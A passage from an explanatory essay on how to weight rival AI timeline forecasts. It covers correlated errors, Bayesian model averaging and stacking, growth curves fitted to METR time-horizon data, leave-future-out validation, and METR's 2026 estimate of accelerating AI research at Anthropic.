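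The methods are less independent than that procedure suggests. They use the same projection of effective compute and the same account of how AI speeds up AI research, and in each forecast one person guessed all the parameters. The measurements also overlap. The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Kokotajlo's estimate of the uplift trend relied on a correction from a version of that index. The comparison with *AI 2027* is not a fully separate check either, because the grading includes the speedup of AI research.

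As with the climate models, averaging cannot remove an error that all the methods share. Suppose the date from each method has an error that all three share, with standard deviation $s$, and an error of its own, with standard deviation $t$. The average of the three dates then has an error with variance

$$s^2 + \frac{t^2}{3}.$$

If $t$ is six months and there is no shared error, the average is typically wrong by about three and a half months. If the shared error instead has a standard deviation of two years, the average is typically wrong by about two years. The three dates would be equally close together in both cases.

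The group's revisions suggest that the shared part can be large. The December 2025 model's median for full coding automation was three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model's, and the group attributed most of the change to how they modelled the automation of AI research. They said these modelling changes had affected their views more than new data had. Any such change would shift the dates from all three methods. Earlier, in August, Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation gave May 2028, while the full model anchored to uplift had a median of October 2027. These dates are not exactly comparable, because the first comes from a single calculation and the second summarises many simulations with varied inputs.

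To set the point at which AI can replace programmers, one method guesses a length of task, another a speedup and the third a level of revenue. If the revenue guess had implied 2040 and the speedup guess 2027, at least one would have been badly wrong. The similar dates are therefore some evidence that the three guesses correspond to about the same level of ability, but they are very little evidence of how soon AI will reach it.

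A better test would use models that different people built from different evidence. Sarma and colleagues give more weight to this kind of agreement, and note that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

### No track record to weight by

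Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026 and found no resolved forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. So nobody can check whether the AGI-related events a forecaster gave a 30% chance happened 30% of the time. Forecasters have track records on short-term, well-specified questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

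Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions of AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions. Most of those predictions were informal and had vague targets, so they are better evidence about loose speculation than about explicit models.

The review also found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, compared with experienced forecasters, who have good records on other questions. In a forecasting tournament on existential risk, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured debate.

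Sarma and colleagues say current forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex-systems researchers. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results.

Sarma and colleagues group the views behind the forecasts into three types instead of averaging the forecasts. Some experts expect larger versions of current systems to be enough for AGI, some expect AGI to need new ideas, and some expect economic change to come slowly even if the technology arrives soon. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners test their strategies against all three views.

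### The closest examples of formal weights

Davidson's semi-informative priors do allow formal posterior weights, though only among variants of one model. As Epoch AI explains, an analyst can give prior probabilities to several update rules and revise them as each year passes without success. Suppose one rule gives a chance of $1/m$ in the first year. After $n$ failures, its chance for the next year is $1/(m + n)$, and the probability it gave to all $n$ failures is

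$$\frac{m - 1}{m - 1 + n}.$$

For example, suppose two rules have equal prior weights, and rule A starts with a chance of 1 in 10 while rule B starts with 1 in 300. If the 64 years from 1956 through 2019 count as failures, the probability of that record is 0.12 under A and 0.82 under B. The posterior weights are therefore 0.13 for A and 0.87 for B, and the mixture's chance for 2020 is 0.4%. If the weights had stayed equal, it would have been 0.8%.

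This is standard BMA, and it works because both rules assign a probability to the same record of failures. The record can shift weight away from rules that gave early success a high probability, but it does little to distinguish between rules that both made a long wait likely. If B's rival started at 1 in 1,000, the posterior weights after 64 failures would be 0.47 and 0.53.

For their November 2026 revision, Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times with different parameter values and kept only the runs that matched METR's recent estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress. This also approximates a posterior calculation, using a crude version of Bayes' rule. But every run comes from the same model, so the procedure reweights parameter values and gives no weight to a growth model or a base-rate model that might have fitted the evidence better.

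## Fitting rival growth curves to AI capability data

Posterior weights and stacking both require rival models that assign probabilities to the same observed outcomes. In AI forecasting, METR's time-horizon data come closest to meeting this requirement, because an analyst can use exponential, faster-than-exponential and S-shaped growth curves to forecast the next AI system's time horizon. The analyst could compute weights for these curves today, but the meaning of the weights would depend on whether the analyst judged the curves by their fit to past data, their forecasts for held-out tasks or their forecasts for later dates.

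### How METR estimates a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as a task's length. Where it has no usable times, an expert estimates the length. Each AI attempts each task several times.

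In a March research note, METR (2026) sets out the curve it fits to each AI's successes and failures. An equivalent form is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the AI's chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is its 50% time horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the odds of success are 4 to 1 on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 on a 16-hour task. This AI's 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

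METR models growth in a separate step. It plots the logarithm of each frontier system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which amounts to exponential growth. The slope depends heavily on where the data start. When METR (2026) introduced the 228-task suite in January, the fitted doubling time was 196 days for data from 2019 onward, 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward.

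### Different curves through the same past

Suppose the horizon is one hour now and was 3.75 minutes two years ago. All three curves below pass through both points. The S-curve levels off at 16 hours, and the hyperbola becomes infinite five years from now.

| Curve | 12 months ago | Now | In 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months | In 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 15.3 min | 1 h | 1.9 h | 3.5 h | 8.5 h | 13 h |
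| Exponential | 15.0 min | 1 h | 2.0 h | 4.0 h | 16 h | 64 h |
| Hyperbola | 13.4 min | 1 h | 2.4 h | 6.3 h | 67 h | 1,900 h |

Over the past two years, the curves differ by at most about 15%. METR (2026) puts the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, which is much larger than the difference between the curves.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the data on systems released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR decided against an S-curve because an S-curve looks exponential early on, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of its ceiling.

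### The February S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier systems released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's mean squared error on those systems was 27 square minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Growth on the fitted curve was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed afterwards, so they argued that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

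Both errors measure fit to past data, and the comparison is biased towards the S-curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally at any length. When error is measured in squared minutes, a 10% miss on the newest system's horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the total, while a 10% miss on a five-minute horizon adds 0.25. Ge and colleagues chose their S-curve to minimise this squared error, and it has three parameters while the exponential has two. They acknowledge both problems.

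They also fitted a two-part exponential model that includes METR's plain exponential as a special case. Its error on past data was 2,875, more than eight times that of the plain exponential. The more flexible model could do worse only because the fitting procedure optimized predictions of success and failure on individual tasks, not this error.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a falling rate, until the last one levels off. If AI progresses this way, further growth depends on another breakthrough, and no curve fitted to past horizons can show whether one will arrive.

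### What later systems did to the plateau

An S-curve of this kind grows fastest at half its ceiling. The frontier systems released closest to June 2025 were o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, with 109. The ceiling is therefore about three and a half hours.

The plateau did not happen. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The corrected estimate is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

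The long-run exponential's forecast was also too low. The newest system in the data used to fit the S-curve was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025. The table shows that figure projected forward a year, using the doubling times METR had estimated on the same older set of tasks.

| Curve | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-curve | 3.5 hours |
| Exponential, data from 2019 (doubling in 196 days) | 10.5 hours |
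| Exponential, data from 2023 (165 days) | 13 hours |
| Exponential, data from 2024 (109 days) | 29 hours |
| Reported outcome | About 40 hours |

The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. The January revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Even so, the S-curve was too low by a factor of about 11 and the long-run exponential by a factor of nearly four. The data's start date made almost as much difference as the choice between an S-curve and an exponential.

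Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for faster growth, but her forecast was still too low. In January 2026, her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

These results count against one fitted S-curve, not against S-curves in general. Refitting the curve today would give a higher ceiling and a later slowdown.

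### Four curves with similar scores

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares four growth curves within a single statistical model. The model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, and each curve is a different assumption about how ability changes over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The dates below are the mean forecasts for reaching a 50% success rate.

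| Path of ability | Parameters | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% interval for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| S-curve | 4 | Almost never | Almost never | None |

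The four curves' total leave-one-out log scores were within about six points of one another. A commenter from METR objected that some of the curves would fit badly if the data went back to 2019. When Moss added the older systems, the largest gap fell to about three points. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from its prior.

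If a planner gave the four paths equal weight, the mixture would give roughly a 25% chance that AI never reaches one-month tasks, simply because the S-curve gets a quarter of the weight. Formal weights wouldn't necessarily be more trustworthy, because plain pseudo-BMA would turn a six-point gap into odds of 400 to 1.

The gap is also a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. Leaving out an AI's result on one task still leaves its results on all the others in the data, so the score mostly tests how well the model describes AIs it was fitted to.

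### Holding out whole families of tasks

Many of METR's tasks are close variants of one another, so holding out a single task may leave a near-copy in the data used for fitting. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead held out whole families of related tasks. They divided 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth. The data covered 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

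Nguyen and Fithian's baseline was a version of METR's curve in which every AI has the same $\beta$, which had already done better in METR's own test on held-out families. The baseline assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their two new models let this relationship curve, and both beat the baseline on all 12 combinations of score and weighting. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

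The fitted relationship is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could distort a growth curve. If an AI's underlying ability improved steadily, its horizon would rise quickly across the flat stretch and then more slowly, which an analyst might mistake for a burst of progress followed by a plateau. The flat stretch doesn't seem to have distorted the trend so far. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' estimated abilities instead of their horizons, the trend matched METR's chart almost exactly. But they warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than those in the 228-task suite.

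Nguyen and Fithian don't test the growth curves. They don't use release dates in their fitting, and they say they don't challenge the exponential trend. Holding out tasks helps an analyst choose the best way to measure an existing AI, but testing a forecast of the next AI requires holding out release dates.

### Leave-future-out validation

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe how to do this. The analyst fits a model to the first $i$ observations, scores its forecast of the next $M$, adds another observation and repeats. If there are $N$ observations and the model needs at least $L$ to make a sensible forecast, the total score is

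$$\sum_{i=L}^{N-M} \log p(y_{i+1}, \dots, y_{i+M} \mid y_1, \dots, y_i).$$

Stacking with these scores chooses the weights whose mixture would have made the best forecasts at the time. This suits trend forecasting, where the analyst wants to extend the curve past its last point. Ordinary leave-one-out validation mostly tests whether a curve can fill a gap. If we removed the horizon from 12 months ago in the earlier example, all three curves would predict it well, since each would still have data on both sides.

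Bürkner and colleagues measured how much leave-one-out validation overstates forecasting accuracy. In simulations with 200 observations, it did so for every process except a constant one, and particularly for those with a trend. They also tested a model of Lake Huron's water level on 98 annual measurements. The model scored −88.9 under leave-one-out validation but only −93.5 on one-year-ahead forecasts.

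Posterior weights already use a form of leave-future-out scoring. The rules of probability allow the marginal likelihood to be split into one-step-ahead forecasts:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The marginal likelihood scores only one-step-ahead forecasts. The first forecast comes entirely from the prior and the next few depend on it heavily, so vague priors strongly affect posterior weights. Leave-future-out stacking avoids most of this problem because it does not score forecasts of the first $L$ observations. It can also score forecasts several steps ahead.

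The length of the forecast matters for AI. In the earlier example, the S-curve and the exponential differ by only about 5% after six months, but by a factor of nearly two after two years. Scoring their forecasts of the next release would hardly distinguish them. Scoring longer forecasts would work better, but the record contains far fewer of those.

### How many data points there are

A growth curve is fitted to few data points because it uses only one horizon per AI, and normally only for systems at the frontier. This is true even though 228 tasks and 26 AIs give about 5,900 pairings, each with several attempts. METR's older suite covered 33 AIs, 17 of them at the frontier. When METR introduced its newer suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 AIs, including 11 at the frontier. Only three of the systems in the long-run trend date from before 2023.

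Repeated attempts at the same task add little information because an AI often gets the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian expected an AI to succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks if attempts were independent, but the actual figure was 83%.

The horizons also share errors, because every AI attempts the same tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the AIs equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope, and therefore the doubling time, could be wrong if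 METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

A few tasks can greatly change the longest time-horizon estimates. Excluding the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite.

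Successive AIs are related as well. Developers build on their previous systems and copy one another's methods, so a system that is ahead of the trend will probably have a successor that is also ahead. If each system's deviation from the trend has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one's, $n$ systems contain roughly as much information about the trend as

$$n \times \frac{1 - 0.5}{1 + 0.5} = \frac{n}{3}$$

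independent ones. The 17 frontier systems would then count as about six. Nobody has established the true correlation, but even 17 independent points would fall short of the 20 that a four-parameter curve needs under the rule of five observations per parameter.

Leave-future-out validation reduces the number further. If an analyst uses the first 8 of the 17 systems for the initial fit and then forecasts four systems ahead, there are only six forecasts to score. These overlap, and Bürkner and colleagues suggest using only every fourth one to estimate the uncertainty, which leaves two.

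### What the weights could learn

Even so few points can reject a curve with a bold short-term forecast. If forecast errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, the reported horizon of about 40 hours favours the long-run exponential over February's S-curve by about 75 to 1. It also favours the exponential fitted from 2024 over the long-run exponential by about 6 to 1.

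These odds depend heavily on the assumed error. With a standard deviation of half a doubling, they become about 30 million to 1 and more than 1,000 to 1. An analyst who understated the noise would therefore become almost certain about the growth rate from one imprecise measurement. Stacking on this one outcome would put all the weight on the exponential fitted from 2024.

The posterior weight of S-curves as a group depends mostly on the prior for their ceiling. If that prior is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one hour to a million hours, reaching 40 hours rules out the lowest 27% of the range. If the surviving S-curves fit as well as the exponential and the two groups started with equal weights, the S-curves would have a weight of 0.42. If the prior had stopped at 100 hours, their weight would be only 0.17. The data and the surviving curves' near-term forecasts are the same in both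 cases.

Stacking avoids that dependence but has trouble weighting curves that still make similar forecasts. An exponential and an S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours make nearly identical forecasts for the next year, so the best-scoring weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, or the reverse, depending on small errors in a few horizons. Those two weightings would give very different forecasts for 2035.

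Neither method could use these data to weight growth curves against the other main kinds of AI forecast. Models of past economic growth and base-rate models that count years without success assign no probability to an AI's time horizon. An added assumption could link either model to time horizons, but the score would then depend on that assumption as well as the model.

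## Whether near-term accuracy identifies the better long-run model

Transformative AI can arrive only once, so stacking has no repeated arrivals to learn from. The weights are also hard to interpret for a single event. A stacking weight is roughly the share of cases in which a model forecasts better than its rivals, so giving a growth model a weight of 0.4 would mean expecting it to forecast best in about 40% of arrivals.

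A model that forecasts transformative AI also predicts many earlier events, and an analyst can score those predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project does something similar when he rescales the rest of the *AI 2027* scenario to match the pace of events so far.

Stacking could use near-term predictions as proxy outcomes if an analyst can score the proxies, the rival models forecast them differently, and the models that forecast them well also forecast transformative AI better.

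### Grading *AI 2027*

Scoring a scenario's near-term predictions is possible but takes a lot of judgement. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity in their scenario had moved, with 1 meaning on schedule. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

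The overall pace of progress relative to the scenario depends on how the grader combines the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 0.58 to 0.66, while the individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. That process would begin in December 2027 at a pace of 0.65 and in May 2027 at a pace of 0.84.

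Some individual grades were also ambiguous. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group originally displayed, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, found AI's speedup of software research behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

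By August 2026, the group estimated the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Some of the rise came from new data, but the group had also dropped older predictions from the evaluation.

Benchmark forecasts are easier to grade, but they become less useful for comparing forecasting models as scores approach 100%, because every sensible forecasting model then predicts nearly the same result. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best AI score rose from about 41% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Cotra warned in March 2026 that METR's own task suite was nearly saturated, which made it hard to tell different levels of ability apart.

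### When rival models agree about the proxy

Growth and base-rate models make no benchmark forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the same data, and all four fit about equally well despite very different long-run forecasts.

In a review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI points out that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree about benchmark scores. A crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, is how much each thinks those scores reveal about progress towards machines that can do every job. Even a perfect forecast of next year's scores would not settle that disagreement.

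ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, gives a numerical example using a model derived from the AI Futures Project's. In this model, AI research has to produce gains that hold up at large scale, and the measures it uses have to track real usefulness. Results at scale are easy to check, so AI can practise improving them, whereas real usefulness is hard to measure. If AI gets better at judging both equally fast, it outperforms top experts at virtually every task in June 2027. If its judgement of real usefulness improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. Both versions could forecast similar benchmark scores for some time, because the assumption concerns what those scores leave out.

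### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's review covers a survey that the AI Digest released, in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025. The table shows six of the questions.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
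| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, but the revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. An outdated starting figure caused part of the error, though Epoch AI thinks the forecast would still have been much too low with the correct one. So even within the same year, forecasts were accurate for one kind of proxy but not for another, and revenue is arguably a closer proxy for AI's effect on society than a benchmark score.

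In the survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. An analyst stacking the two groups' forecasts would therefore have had little reason to favour either. However, 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about people who expect them next century.

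The ranking was clearer over a longer period of faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

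Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and AI had nearly reached that score by September 2026.

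Superforecasters' poor results are evidence against assuming that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. The ranking is weaker evidence about which AI timeline model is best. AI progressed quickly throughout the period, so anyone who had forecast rapid progress did well on most questions at once. Suppose two models' score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. Then *n* questions contain about as much information as

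$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, 20 questions count as about 3, and no number of questions would count as more than 3.3. This weakens the reply that many intermediate predictions can stand in for repeated cases. More years would help more than more questions about the same year.

The ranking also depends on which proxies the analyst includes. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, so a growth economist could reasonably argue that GDP should count for more than FrontierMath. The forecasts that greatly underestimated progress in mathematics did as well on GDP as the others.

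### From a good record to a good long-run forecast

Even a long and informative record tells a planner only as much about the distant future as the carry-over of skill allows. Suppose there are two models, and the record gives a probability *q* that model A is the better near-term forecaster. If the better near-term forecaster has a chance *c* of also being the better long-run one, the probability that A is better in the long run is

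$$qc + (1-q)(1-c).$$

With *q* at 0.99 and *c* at 0.9, that is 0.89. With *c* at 0.6, it is only 0.60, and a longer record could not raise it any further. An analyst would normally estimate *c* from past cases with known long-run outcomes, but there are none for transformative AI, so *c* has to come from judgement about how the models work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons for 80% success that analysts inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from converting one index into another. But if most of it is real, a curve could forecast METR's benchmark perfectly and still greatly overstate what AI can do in a research lab today.

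The biological anchors model was accurate on some inputs and not others. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that Cotra and Davidson were about right on developers' willingness to spend and the price of computation, but far too low on algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. The model would still have scored well if judged only on spending and prices.

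Intermediate results were still useful here because they showed where the error was. A forecaster can replace the 30% with a better number and keep the rest of the model. That is easier to justify than using the same results to set a weight, since a corrected growth rate for algorithms is useful even if nobody knows *c*. But the correction does not test the model's central assumption, that a certain amount of computation is enough for a transformative system.

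The same evidence can also move forecasts for near and distant dates in opposite directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats the lack of unusually fast progress that year as a reason to lower the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028. Steady progress also made the time-horizon trend look more reliable, which was some reason to raise the chance of reaching full automation by 2033. The post gives more weight to the reasons for lowering the 2033 estimate, but another forecaster could reasonably do the opposite.

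### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff had worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

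Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that data from public models alone could fit a single jump with no other change in the rate of progress. The sustained acceleration appears only when the analysis includes unreleased models.

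Lifland and colleagues concluded that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Roughly, a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is about 0.7. With the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same share would give only 1.3, which is the top of the range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The size of the surprise therefore depends on which of METR's analyses one uses.

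A speedup of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the same group had judged that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and in February it had listed AI's speedup of software research among the measures that were behind. Within nine months, this proxy had gone from lagging the scenario to being a reason to think the scenario was too slow.

### Updating inside a model that was wrong

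Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, which used Kokotajlo's parameter values, the chance of AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated paths that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those paths was February 2027 for the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

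They also tried requiring each path to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the dates later, because in paths that matched only the November figure, the speedup typically grew faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

This filtering is Bayesian updating of the parameters $\theta$ inside a single model $M$, given the estimated speedup $a$:

$$p(\theta \mid a, M) = \frac{p(a \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)}{p(a \mid M)}.$$

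The denominator is the probability of the evidence under the model. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of the surviving paths add up to 100%, whether 4% or 0.04% of the original paths survived. The filtered forecast therefore looks just as confident however poorly the model predicted the evidence.

BMA would use that denominator as the model's marginal likelihood. If a rival with a starting weight of 0.1 had given such a speedup a 30% chance, and the AI Futures model had given it 4%, the rival's weight would rise to 0.45. But a model with much later dates would probably have given the speedup less than 4%. If it had given 0.5%, the evidence would favour the AI Futures model by 8 to 1, although both had forecast badly. Stacking on this result would also give more weight to whichever model was least wrong.

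Filtering works well if the model's equations are right and its parameters merely had unlikely values. Lifland and colleagues are not confident of that. They say the model was wrong, and they consider both different parameter values and changes to its structure as explanations. They call this analysis highly preliminary and draw no strong conclusions. In one extrapolation, they start from the inference that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently raised AI's speedup of software research by a larger factor than before.

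The cause matters because it affects what happens next. Suppose a train that normally takes four hours reaches the halfway station one hour after its scheduled departure instead of two. A model in which only the train's speed can vary implies that it is travelling twice as fast as usual and will arrive in another hour. If the train left an hour early and is travelling at its normal speed, it is still two hours away.

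Extra computing power for experiments, rather than additional help from AI, could explain some of the acceleration. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR did not rule it out as an important cause. A model by Greenblatt implies that if experimental computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI.

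Tadepalli also doubts the reported productivity gains. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI sped up their own work by as much as 12 times. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. From the OpenAI answer, Tadepalli calculates that the latest AI speeds up researchers' labour about 1.3-fold and overall progress only about 1.1-fold. These estimates probably understate AI's total contribution, because they measure the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful.

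### Simple extrapolations and the step beyond AI research

As well as using the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends directly, partly because the recent pace was already well above the historical one and would bring the milestone closer even without further acceleration. These extrapolations don't require the full model's account of how automation feeds back into progress. The filtered model was still useful for representing that feedback, forecasting beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher, and checking which parameter values were plausible in one of the extrapolations.

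| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to match 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in AI's speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff's reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

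The simple methods gave dates five months to well over a year later than the filtered model did. They are a useful check on it but not independent confirmation, since several use Anthropic's data. After considering all the methods, every author thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50% and warned that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically.

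A system that outperforms AI researchers might still be some way from transforming society. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with later timelines often accept that this automation may come soon, but think progress in other fields must wait for data from those fields. They can therefore grant that METR's estimate does well on a proxy while disputing the proxy's link to the final outcome.

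Similarly, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards that automation setting off ever faster progress. He splits the feedback loop into stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings convinced him that the first link was much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the second only slightly.

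Davidson thinks the evidence rules out the view, held by some economists, that a shortage of computing power for experiments should already have prevented extra labour from speeding up research this much. He considers it more plausible that the shortage will start to matter later. A forecaster who expects that would have predicted the same results for 2026 as one who expects no shortage at all.

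## Choosing weights, or doing without them, when no score exists

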